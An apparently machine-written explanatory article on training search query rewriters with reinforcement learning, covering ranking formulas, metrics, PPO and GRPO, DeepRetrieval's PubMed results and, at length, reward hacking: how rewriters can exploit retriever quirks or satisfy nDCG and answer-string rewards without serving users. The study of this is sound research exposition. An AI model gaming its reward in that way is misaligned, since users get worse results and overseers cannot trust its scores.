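# Reinforcement-learned query rewriting for black-box search engines: gains and risks

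## Search engines, query rewriting and reinforcement learning

Query rewriting means changing the words of a search request before it reaches the search engine, so that the engine returns more useful documents. People do this by hand when a first search disappoints and they try again with other words. A query rewriter is a model that does it automatically, taking a user's question and writing the query that the engine will receive. Since the 2010s, researchers have trained such models by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Here the attempts are queries, and the score is computed from the search results.

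Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no access to the engine's internals. Most commercial search engines are black boxes. Anyone can send a query and read the results, but the ranking method, its parameters and the document index are hidden. The results alone are enough for a rewriter to learn which phrasings work on a given engine. The main uncertainty about the technique is whether the rewriter learns to search well or only learns the quirks of one engine.

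### How a retriever ranks documents

The retriever is the part of a search system that takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. Larger systems add other components. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (Zhu, Yuan et al., 2023) describes a pipeline with a query rewriter, then the retriever, then a reranker that reorders the retrieved documents with a slower but more precise method, and finally a reader, usually a language model, that turns the documents into an answer. How good a query is depends mostly on how the retriever matches documents to it.

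BM25, a ranking formula from the early 1990s that is still in wide use, counts words. For a query q and a document d it computes

score(q, d) = sum over the query words t of IDF(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

where tf is the number of times the word t occurs in the document, L is the document's length and Lavg is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are settings of the engine, commonly between 1.2 and 2 for k₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b. IDF(t) is the weight of the word, and it grows with rarity: if n of the N documents in the collection contain t, then IDF(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them weighs 9.2, and a word that occurs in 100,000 of them weighs 2.2.

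The fraction after the weight limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, one occurrence of a word adds 45% of the word's weight to the score, two add about 62% and ten add 89%. Because of the length term, the same count adds less in a long document than in a short one. Word order and meaning don't affect the score. A query word that is missing from the document adds nothing, even if the document contains a perfect synonym.

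A dense retriever tries to compare meanings instead. A neural network turns the query into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and turns each document into another, and the retriever ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used two networks, one for questions (E₁) and one for passages (E₂), each with an output of 768 numbers. The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors:

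sim(q, p) = E₁(q) · E₂(p)

Training raised this product for a question and a passage that answers it, and lowered it for the same question paired with other passages. A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute the vectors for all 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance. At search time it only has to encode the question and look for the nearest vectors. A network now learns the vectors, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the geometry to 1975, when Salton and colleagues represented texts as vectors of word weights and ranked them by the angle to the query.

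### Why questions and answers use different words

Someone who asks a question usually does not know the wording of the document that answers it. Specialists call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron a villain. Under BM25, the words "bad" and "guy" add nothing to that passage's score, but a dense retriever may have learned to place "bad guy" near "villain". Nogueira (2019), in *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, compares the searcher to a tourist who has to learn the names of a city's streets and landmarks before asking for directions, and adds that the problem is worse in fields such as medicine and law, where outsiders face many unfamiliar terms.

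The problem is common. On MS MARCO, a collection of real users' Bing questions, Nogueira reports that BM25 places a relevant paragraph in the top ten for only 40% of questions. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports that for 988 of 6,980 queries in the same collection, or 14%, the right passage was not among BM25's first 1,000 results out of 8.84 million. Some of these misses may be faults of the data, since the annotators marked very few passages per question and an unmarked passage may have answered it equally well. Still, a reader that receives only the top ten paragraphs will often not get one that answers the question.

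Dense retrieval narrows the vocabulary gap between queries and documents but doesn't close it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever found a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another set, SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions were looking at the passage and reused its words. Word counting is hard to beat when the query and document share a vocabulary, and a rewriter can be seen as an attempt to create that overlap.

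### Recall and nDCG

To train a rewriter on search results, somebody has to turn a list of documents into a number. The simplest choice is recall@k, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first k results:

recall@k = relevant documents in the first k results / all relevant documents

If four documents are relevant and three of them appear in the first 40 results, recall@40 is 0.75, regardless of their order within the 40.

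Order does matter for nDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, define it, each result contributes its degree of relevance, divided by a discount that grows with its rank. With the first k results and degrees of relevance y₁ to yₖ,

DCG@k = y₁ / log₂(2) + y₂ / log₂(3) + … + yₖ / log₂(k + 1)

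and nDCG@k is this sum divided by the sum that the best possible ordering would earn. The division keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose two documents are relevant and the engine ranks them first and third. The sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the best possible sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and nDCG is 0.92.

Many training sets list a single relevant document for each question, and then the arithmetic is short. The best possible sum is 1, so nDCG@10 is simply 1 / log₂(rank + 1):

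| Rank of the one relevant document | recall@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 11 or lower | 0 | 0 |

A rewrite that lifts the relevant document from third place to first doubles nDCG@10 and leaves recall@10 unchanged. A rewrite that lifts it from rank 500 to rank 11 improves neither metric. nDCG discounts lower ranks because users are less likely to look at documents further down the list. The logarithmic form of the discount was more a convention than a derived result, at least until Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, it reliably distinguishes between two substantially different ranking functions.

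### Training on a score alone

The usual way to train a neural network is to show it the right output, measure the error and adjust every parameter in the direction that reduces it. This fails for query rewriting for two reasons. First, a researcher may know which document answers a question, but nobody knows which query would bring that document to the top on a particular engine. Second, the adjustment requires a derivative, the rate at which the score changes when a parameter changes slightly. Queries consist of whole words, rankings jump from one order to another, and a black-box engine provides no formula to differentiate. Zhu and colleagues note that online shops are a partial exception, because they often have logs from earlier rewriting systems that supply examples to learn from. General search has few such examples.

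Reinforcement learning gets around both obstacles by trial. The model samples a query, the engine returns documents, and a short program scores them. The update then makes the sampled query more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. In the simplest such rule, REINFORCE, the direction of the update for a question x and a sampled query q is

(R − R̄) × gradient of log π(q | x)

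where R is the score, R̄ is a baseline (the score one would have expected) and π(q | x) is the probability that the model gave to the query. The only thing to differentiate is the model's own probability, and the trainer has full access to that. The engine contributes one number. What the method does not remove is the need for labels of some sort, because a program cannot compute recall without knowing which documents are relevant.

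In reinforcement learning, a **policy** is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Here the policy is the rewriter, a language model that writes its query one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole query is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question and the tokens before it. In the standard terms used by Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, the state is the question plus the query so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model produces its stop token.

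**Reward.** The reward is a score for each query, and training tries to raise its average over the queries that the policy samples. A retrieval reward, such as recall or nDCG, depends only on the documents that the query retrieves. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct after a reader has processed those documents. Both are computed after the complete query has been sent and apply to the query as a whole, so neither can be traced to a particular word.

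**KL penalty.** A policy that chases a score can drift a long way from ordinary language. To hold it back, trainers often subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model π₀, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

R − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(q | x) / π₀(q | x)) over queries sampled from the current policy. If training has raised the probability of a query from 0.002 to 0.2, the logarithm for that query is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the deduction is 0.46, nearly half of a perfect recall score. With β at 0.001, it is only 0.0046. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so useful and useless changes of the same size are penalized equally.

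**PPO.** Proximal Policy Optimization, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits the size of each update. The trainer samples a batch of queries from a frozen copy of the policy and then improves the live policy on that batch. For each token, let k be the live policy's probability divided by the frozen copy's, and let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

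min(k × A, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip holds k within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage loses nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20%. A few lucky searches therefore cannot overturn the policy in a single step. The advantage comes from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict the reward. Training that network costs memory and time, and its early predictions are poor.

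**GRPO.** Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The policy writes several queries for the same question, the engine runs all of them, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of query i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four queries for a question have nDCG scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. PPO's clipping still applies, and trainers usually keep a KL penalty as well. When all the queries score the same, for example because every one finds the document at rank 1 or none finds it, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

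### From selecting words to reasoning about them

*Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Nogueira and Cho, 2017) gave the approach its present form. Older systems expanded queries with synonyms from a dictionary or, in pseudo-relevance feedback, with words from the top documents returned by the search. The closest earlier work with reinforcement learning, from 2016, filled in query templates for particular domains. Nogueira and Cho wanted a program that could learn to use any search engine, on open-ended queries, for any task that supplied a reward.

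Nogueira and Cho's system first searches with the user's query unchanged and collects documents from the results. Every word in the query and those documents becomes a candidate. A neural network assigns each candidate a probability based on the original query, the candidate and its neighbouring words. During training the system draws words at random according to these probabilities, and in use it keeps every word above a threshold. The chosen words form the new query, and the reward is the recall@40 of a second search with that query. Nogueira and Cho trained the network using REINFORCE with a learned baseline. In early runs the probabilities became so peaked that the model stopped trying new words, so they added a term that favours a more even spread.

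They tested the system on three tasks. In TREC-CAR the query is the title of a Wikipedia article plus the title of one of its sections, and the relevant documents are that section's paragraphs. In the Jeopardy task the query is a clue from the quiz show and the target is the Wikipedia article about the answer. In the third, which they built from Microsoft Academic, the query is the title of a paper and the targets are the papers that it cites. Recall@40, in percent, came out as follows:

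| Query sent to the engine | TREC-CAR | Jeopardy | Microsoft Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best expansion without a trained selector | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Best selector from supervised learning | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Best selector from reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

Reinforcement learning performed best on all three tasks, though the size of its gain depends on the comparison. On Jeopardy, the trained rewriter beat the original query by 10.3 points, but plain expansion alone beat it by 7.1. Reinforcement learning beat supervised learning by 2.6 points on the first two tasks and 1.1 on the third. Nogueira and Cho estimated the performance ceiling by letting models overfit small slices of the test data, and their estimate suggests that the rewriter was missing many better queries.

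The search engine in these experiments was Lucene, an open-source library, with BM25 as its ranking formula. The formula is public, but the training made no use of it, so the engine was treated as a black box by choice. The rewriter was trained and tested on the same engine, so the experiments don't show how it would have done on another.

Some of its behaviour already reflected the reward. The best model's queries averaged 47 words and included fillers such as "the", because recall does not penalise harmless extra words. A variant that chose words one after another needed only 15 words for nearly the same recall. The added words also depended on the training task. Given the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the model trained on the Jeopardy task added proper names such as "Tunxis", which might be the answer to a clue, whereas the model trained on the citation task added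 "library" and "arts center", which cover different aspects of the subject.

Large language models then made it possible to rewrite queries with just a prompt and no training. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues sort the rewritten queries into rephrased questions, keywords, and passages that contain a tentative answer. They also report that expanding the query tends to help weak ranking models and hurt strong ones.

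Ma and colleagues based most of the reward on the final answer. A T5 model with 770 million parameters rewrote questions for Bing, and ChatGPT, the reader, answered from the results. The rewriter first learned to imitate ChatGPT rewrites that had led to correct answers, and then trained with PPO. Its reward combined the correctness of the answer with a fixed bonus if the retrieved text contained the answer, or a fixed deduction if it did not. On AmbigNQ, a set of disambiguated questions, the share of searches that turned up the answer rose from 76.4% with the original question to 82.2% with the rewritten one, but the share of exactly correct answers rose only from 45.8% to 47.8%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, prompted ChatGPT still rewrote slightly better than the trained model. *MaFeRw* (2024) took a similar approach to conversations, with a PPO reward that combined several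 signals, including the similarity of the query to the right document and the quality of the generated answer.

In 2025 the rewriter became a language model that writes out its reasoning before it writes a query. DeepRetrieval is the best-known system of this kind trained with a retrieval reward. Search-R1 and similar systems such as ReSearch and R1-Searcher, which also appeared that year, are search agents, a different type of system. A follow-up study of Search-R1's training choices was published the same year.

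### One query or a whole search

A single-step rewriter writes its query once, before retrieval. It then receives a reward, and a separate model may answer the question. A search agent, by contrast, is a language model that reasons, issues a query, reads the results, decides whether to search again, and finally answers. Zhu and colleagues name OpenAI's WebGPT as the pioneer of this type. Ma and colleagues contrast their one-turn design with agents that call the language model many times for each question, which takes more computation but lets later queries build on earlier results. However, Nogueira and Cho, whose system allowed repeated rewriting, found no significant gain from rewriting more than once.

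The distinction matters for reading the evidence because the two kinds of system usually train on different signals. A rewriter with a retrieval reward gets a score for each query, so a change in wording can be compared directly with a change in the ranking. An agent with an outcome reward gets one score at the end for its reasoning, all its queries and its answer. If it answers correctly after three searches, the update makes all three queries more likely, including any that found nothing useful. If it could have answered without searching, it can still earn the full reward with queries that contributed nothing.

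## Theory: what a retrieval reward teaches and what it leaves out

In a retrieval reward, the wording of a query counts only through the ranking that it produces. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, write the reward for their query rewriter as

reward = Metric(results of the rewritten query, ground truth) + format

where the ground truth is a set of labelled documents or known answers, and the format term pays for keeping to the required layout. Two queries in the right layout that bring back the same list earn the same reward, even if one states the question clearly and the other is close to gibberish.

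### From ranking to bias

Retriever bias is a retriever's systematic preference for certain forms of text, such as a particular length or wording, independent of relevance. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) measures it by comparing the scores a retriever gives, for the same query, to two documents that state the same facts but differ in surface form. An unbiased retriever would give a difference near zero.

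It is a short step from such a preference to a trained habit. Let s(q, d) be the retriever's score for query q and document d. The labelled document d* outranks a competitor d′ when

s(q, d*) − s(q, d′) > 0

A rewrite can widen this gap by stating the user's need more precisely or by imitating a surface form that the labelled documents happen to share. Training reinforces both according to how much they improve the rank.

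Three conditions limit the argument. First, the bias's effect has to depend on the query. If a retriever gives short documents the same bonus whatever the query, no rewording can change that bonus. Second, the labelled documents have to share the favoured feature across many questions, or wording that exploits the bias will not raise the average reward. Third, the policy has to sample such wording at least occasionally, since each update uses queries it has sampled. Training will therefore tend to reinforce this wording where it raises the reward, but the argument does not show how much of a rewriter's skill consists of such habits.

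*Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Contriever, a dense retriever trained on pairs of text spans from the same Wikipedia article. The paper's rewriter turned "Is it possible to be white and latino?" into "Being white and Latino", after reasoning that a statement might suit Contriever better than a yes/no question. The rewrite arguably expresses what the user wants to know less well, because it drops the question, but it scored an nDCG@10 of 0.965.

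Jiang and colleagues found that rewrites by large commercial models often lowered the scores of BGE, a dense retriever that had already been trained on questions from several of their test collections. They suggest that these rewrites, although they may look more informative, depart from the query patterns BGE learned. *When should I search more* (2026) concludes that a query's quality depends on the retriever and may not match human intuition.

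### One GRPO step

Suppose the question is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" and the training set lists one relevant document. The policy samples four rewrites:

| Rewrite | Rank of the document | nDCG@10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves turn yellow as chlorophyll breaks down | 1 | 1 | +1.3 |
| autumn leaf colour change cause | 2 | 0.63 | +0.3 |
| Why do leaves change colour in autumn? | 3 | 0.50 | −0.1 |
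| What happens to pigments in deciduous trees before winter? | not found | 0 | −1.5 |

The mean reward is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the winning rewrite has an advantage of (1 − 0.53) / 0.36, or about 1.3. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives every token of an output the same advantage. The update therefore favours "as" and "chlorophyll" alike, along with any reasoning the model wrote before the query. The unchanged question found the document, but its reward was below the group's average, so the update pushes its probability down slightly.

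The winning rewrite may have won because the model knew the answer and wrote it into the query, which is called knowledge injection. The retriever may also work better with statements than with questions. Or the rewrite may have won because the document contains "chlorophyll", a rare word that BM25 would weight heavily. All three explanations fit the same ranks, and so give the same advantages and the same update, which means the training step can't distinguish between them. The difference matters later, because knowledge injection can send the search towards the wrong documents when the model's belief is false, and a habit of writing statements may fail on another retriever. The rewrite about pigments, which a biology teacher might have liked best, gets the largest update of the four, and that update makes it less likely.

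Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies very small differences in reward. If three rewrites put the document third and one puts it fourth, the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.43, and the advantages are about +0.6 for the three and −1.7 for the other. Losing a single place now brings a larger penalty than missing the document altogether did in the table. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that such magnification helps when the differences are real and hurts when they are mostly noise. If a fixed retriever ranks the document slightly higher for one phrasing, it does so every time, so the effect can build up over training instead of averaging out as random noise would.

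For pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's division also shifts weight between questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight on a small improvement as 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate on the question. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, so GRPO heavily weights the last small gains on questions that the engine already handles well. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, weights all improvements equally.

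### What each reward design leaves out

Every reward in use checks something that stands in for the user's purpose, and it can err in both directions.

| Reward computed from | A search can score without helping when | A search can help without scoring when |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled documents | the labelled document is outdated or covers only part of the need | it finds a good document that nobody labelled |
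| An answer string in the results | the string occurs in an unrelated passage | the passage words the answer differently |
| The final answer | the model already knew the answer | the reader misuses good documents |
| A mixture | success on one part hides failure on another | the part that it improves carries little weight |

A reward based on labelled documents is the closest measure of what a single-step rewriter controls. Yuan and colleagues chose nDCG over recall so that a rewrite would also earn more when the right passage ranked higher. When labels are sparse, this penalises a rewrite that brings up a better but unlabelled passage, because the labelled passage moves down.

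Answer strings are cheaper to use because nobody has to label documents. Jiang and colleagues used them for factual questions and set the reward by the rank at which an answer appeared. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes a weakness of this approach, which is that an answer string can occur in a passage about something else. The problem is worst for short answers. If the answer is "1971", many irrelevant pages will earn the reward.

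An outcome reward comes closer to what the user wants, at least for factual questions, but gives the policy little information about its searches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two common versions, an exact match with the reference answer and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticize such rewards for crediting useless searches when the answer is right. Huang and colleagues point out that two attempts with wrong answers both get zero, even if one found part of the evidence and the other found none.

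Some rewards combine retrieval and answer quality to fill these gaps. In one design by Huang and colleagues, the reward is the answer's F1 score plus 0.25 times the evidence coverage, the share of subquestions whose supporting passages the agent has found. An agent that finds all the evidence but answers wrongly gets 0.25, more than an agent that finds none and gets an F1 of 0.2. The researchers kept the weight low after checking on saved runs that it left most rankings by answer quality unchanged.

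The designer also has to decide what counts as progress. Huang and colleagues use the question "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" It has three parts: the monarch, the father and the father's dynasty. A search that finds evidence for the monarch and the dynasty, but not for the link between father and son, scores 0.67 under plain coverage and 0.33 if a fact counts only once the facts it depends on have been found. *QREF* (2026) starts from a list of entities that a good search should find and compares the original queries with the refined ones, entity by entity. This measures what the rewriting added, but only for entities on the list.

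Each term added to the reward can create a new loophole. The survey describes a retry reward that grows with the number of repeated searches as long as the output has a valid format, so on its own it would reward pointless searches. Liu and colleagues warn that simply adding up rewards for each step may invite reward hacking, and they apply a rising penalty from the third search onwards.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

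Reward gaming means raising the training score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score stands for. Most papers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average that a policy π earns under the training reward, and J₂(π) its average under the true reward, which expresses what the designer actually wants. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

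J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

nDCG is hackable by this definition. Suppose rewriter A always puts the right document third, while rewriter B puts it first for 60% of questions and misses it for the other 40%. A's average nDCG is 0.5 and B's is 0.6, so training favours B. Now suppose users value a document in first place at 1, one in third place at 0.9 and a missing one at 0. The average value to users is then 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. nDCG puts the three outcomes in the same order as users do, but it favours the rewriter that is worse for them because it gives too little credit for third place.

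Missing labels can have the same effect. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. Similarly, if a collection has three equally useful documents but only one is labelled, a query that finds only the labelled document scores higher than a query that finds the other two.

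Nearly every pair of rewards meets the definition of hackability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose actions at random, the only exceptions are pairs that rank every policy identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked in practice. For query rewriting, the definition confirms that there is a gap between the retrieval reward and the intended goal, but it can't be used to predict whether training will exploit that gap.

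*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The training reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the training reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition suits query rewriting better because the untrained model is a natural base policy, and people could compare its search results with those of the trained model.

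*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriters trained on nDCG@10 tended to settle on copying the user's question unchanged, because BGE already did well with the original. The paper calls this reward hacking and subtracts a fixed penalty for exact copies. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the original questions scored 0.663 and the untrained model's rewrites 0.637. Unless nDCG misjudges the results here, a policy that learns to copy serves users slightly better than the one it started from, so it does not meet either definition of reward hacking. The problem was exploration. Plain training did not find the better rewrites, which must have existed because the full SAGE system reached about 0.69.

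### Three meanings of "exploiting" an engine

The subtitle of Jiang and colleagues' paper speaks of "Hacking Real Search Engines", and there the word describes an achievement. A rewriter can exploit an engine in at least three senses:

- **Learning its query language.** The medical search engine PubMed accepts Boolean operators such as AND and OR, and Jiang and colleagues regard precise Boolean expressions as crucial to their results on real engines. A manual could teach the same thing.
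- **Using a quirk of its ranking.** Rephrasing a question as a statement because Contriever ranks better that way is an example. This knowledge comes from experience with the engine.
- **Satisfying the metric without serving the user.** A query that earns an answer-string reward from an unrelated passage does this.

There is a good case for treating a rewriter's knowledge of the query language and ranking quirks as ordinary skill rather than bias. An expert librarian knows which database needs subject headings and which works better with a few plain keywords, and learned much of this by trial and error. The library patron never sees the query and cares only about the documents. If the labelled documents really are what the user needs, an odd query that finds them is as good as an elegant one.

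But the librarian has talked to the reader and can see when the results are off the subject, whereas the policy receives only a number. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training in which an automatic checker passes or fails each output, and some outputs pass although they fail the real task. The training objective is the total probability of passing, so it does not depend on how that total divides between correct outputs and accepted errors. Suppose 60% of outputs pass and a tenth of those are errors, so 54% of all outputs are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 80% but 40% of those are errors, only 48% of all outputs are correct, even though the reward has risen.

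Moya and colleagues also prove that the errors cannot be detected from the training record. The checker gives the same verdicts whether every passing output is correct or some are wrong, so the samples, scores and updates follow the same distribution in both cases, and no analysis of them can distinguish the two. Collecting more verdicts from the same checker does not help, but audits do because they add information about the real task. To audit a rewriter, someone would read a sample of the high-scoring results and judge whether they meet the user's need.

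The proof assumes that the checker never fails a correct output, an assumption that sparse relevance labels do not meet. It also rules out only a guarantee, so a rewriter could still turn out well by luck, and the proof does not show that rewriters game their rewards. But it does explain why a high retrieval score is weak evidence that the rewriter has acquired the librarian's kind of skill. Relying on ranking quirks is also riskier than relying on a documented query language, because the operator of a black-box search engine can change the ranking without telling anyone.

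### What the KL penalty limits

For an objective with a KL penalty, such as Jiang and colleagues use, the best possible policy π* depends in a known way on the starting model π₀. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this to compare any two outputs:

π*(q₁) / π*(q₂) = π₀(q₁) / π₀(q₂) × exp((R(q₁) − R(q₂)) / β)

If a quirky query puts the relevant document first and a plain one puts it third, their nDCG scores differ by 0.5. With β at 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the quirky query over the plain one by a factor of 1.6 relative to the starting model. The factor is about 150 with β at 0.1, and about 270,000 at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Liu and colleagues train search agents with β at 0.001, which would give a factor with 218 digits. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the calculation, so these figures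 describe what the objective favours, not how any trained model behaves. They show that a small β does little to resist a persistent difference in reward.

Adopting some quirks also incurs little penalty, because a phrase like "Being white and Latino" is fluent English that a language model might well write anyway. The penalty measures only distance from the starting policy, so it has the same value whether or not the passing outputs are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that it therefore cannot guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct outputs. If training has made a correct output more likely than it was at the start, pulling the policy back makes the accepted errors more common again.

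The penalty does help in some settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without it when the score came from a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements, and the penalized policy did much better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why. Such a reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs and is reliable only near them. The penalty keeps the policy near those outputs, but also limits what it can learn. This reasoning applies only partly to nDCG, because a program computes nDCG correctly for any query, and labels can be missing even for queries that the starting model would have written.

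Laidlaw and colleagues' concern about correlation does carry over, because nDCG may track usefulness well for ordinary queries and badly for queries unlike anything a person would type. They prove that a strong enough penalty for leaving the base policy gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Their theory favours chi-squared divergence over KL divergence because it penalises large departures much more heavily. For a query that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the KL term is 4.6 and the chi-squared term is 99. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, but not on search engines, chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive to the choice of weight and often reached a higher true reward.

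## Training experiments: how much retrieval improves

The simplest test of a retrieval reward is to train a rewriter on one engine and then measure that engine's results on new questions. DeepRetrieval, which Jiang and colleagues trained on two live medical search engines, achieved some of the largest gains on such a test.

### DeepRetrieval on PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov

The rewriter was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. PubMed indexes medical papers and ClinicalTrials.gov lists clinical trials. Both accept queries from programs, so the training software could send each sampled query to the real engine and score the results. Training used PPO with a KL weight of only 0.001.

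The questions came from systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on one medical question. Each question specifies the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. The correct documents are the studies the review cited. Jiang and colleagues trained on 12,801 questions for PubMed and 5,074 for ClinicalTrials.gov, and tested on another 4,217 and 1,692, respectively.

The reward was a retrieval score plus a format score. For these two engines the retrieval score depended on recall in the first 3,000 results, in steps:

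| Recall in the first 3,000 results | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 5 |
| 50% to 70% | 4 |
| 40% to 50% | 3 |
| 30% to 40% | 1 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.5 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.1 |
| below 5% | −3.5 |

The small rewards for low recall matter at the start of training, when the model's recall averaged less than 10% and rewarding only good queries would have given it little to learn from. A query that finds 70% of the studies earns as much as one that finds them all. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the results or the number of irrelevant papers among them. This partly suits systematic reviewers, who want every relevant study and expect to screen long lists, although 3,000 records is a lot to screen.

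The table below shows recall, in percent, in the first 3,000 results. For the prompted models, it gives the better score from two prompts, one with written reasoning and one without.

| Query writer | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 9.46 | 7.97 |
| GPT-4o | 19.72 | 16.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.94 | 18.41 |
| LEADS, an earlier supervised system | 24.68 | 32.11 |
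| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.07 | 63.18 |

The cleanest comparison is between the 3-billion-parameter model before and after training. Its score rose from under 10% to 65% on the same engine and questions, so the training must account for the gain. The model had not seen the test questions, so it didn't memorize good queries for them.

The comparison can't separate general search skill from adaptation to PubMed, because the engine was the same in training and testing. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts separate DeepRetrieval models for PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and BM25. Only experiments that change the retriever can show how much of its improvement one of these models would keep on another engine.

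The margin over GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs more careful interpretation. Both models date from 2024 and wrote their queries without any feedback from PubMed, whereas the small model was trained with that feedback on thousands of questions. For models of that generation, then, training on a search engine beat general ability without such training. We can't infer from this how a current model would do with a good prompt. The paper's abstract also describes the win over the two commercial models in general terms, while Jiang and colleagues specify 11 of 13 datasets on their project page.

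### A learned Boolean query

One of the paper's examples concerns desmopressin, a drug that reduces bleeding. The review behind it cited 27 papers.

| The user's question | DeepRetrieval's query |
|---|---|
| Population: patients undergoing perioperative procedures. Intervention: desmopressin administration. Comparison: standard care without desmopressin. Outcome: minimising perioperative allogeneic blood transfusion. | ((DDAVP) AND (Perioperative Procedures OR Blood Transfusion OR Desmopressin OR Anticoagulant)) AND (Randomized Controlled Trial) |

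Small changes in wording have large effects here. When Jiang and colleagues joined the four parts of the question with OR, PubMed returned none of the 27 papers in the first 3,000 results. GPT-4o's query required "perioperative", "desmopressin" and "blood transfusion" together and found 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's query had the same structure but included "surgery" as an alternative to "perioperative" and DDAVP, another name for the drug, as an alternative to "desmopressin". It found 20.

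DeepRetrieval's query, by contrast, requires the drug but sets loose conditions on nearly everything else, since any one of four terms satisfies the middle group. "Anticoagulant" is an odd choice for a drug that helps blood clot, but adding a term to a group joined by OR can only let more papers in.

The last condition limits results to randomized controlled trials, which the user never asked for. Reviews of treatments mostly cite such trials, so this filter removes papers unlikely to be labelled correct. A medical librarian preparing a systematic review might well add the same filter, but it would remove the useful papers for someone who wanted case reports of side effects. Training rewards the filter in either case, as long as the labelled papers are mostly trials.

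### Why imitation fell short

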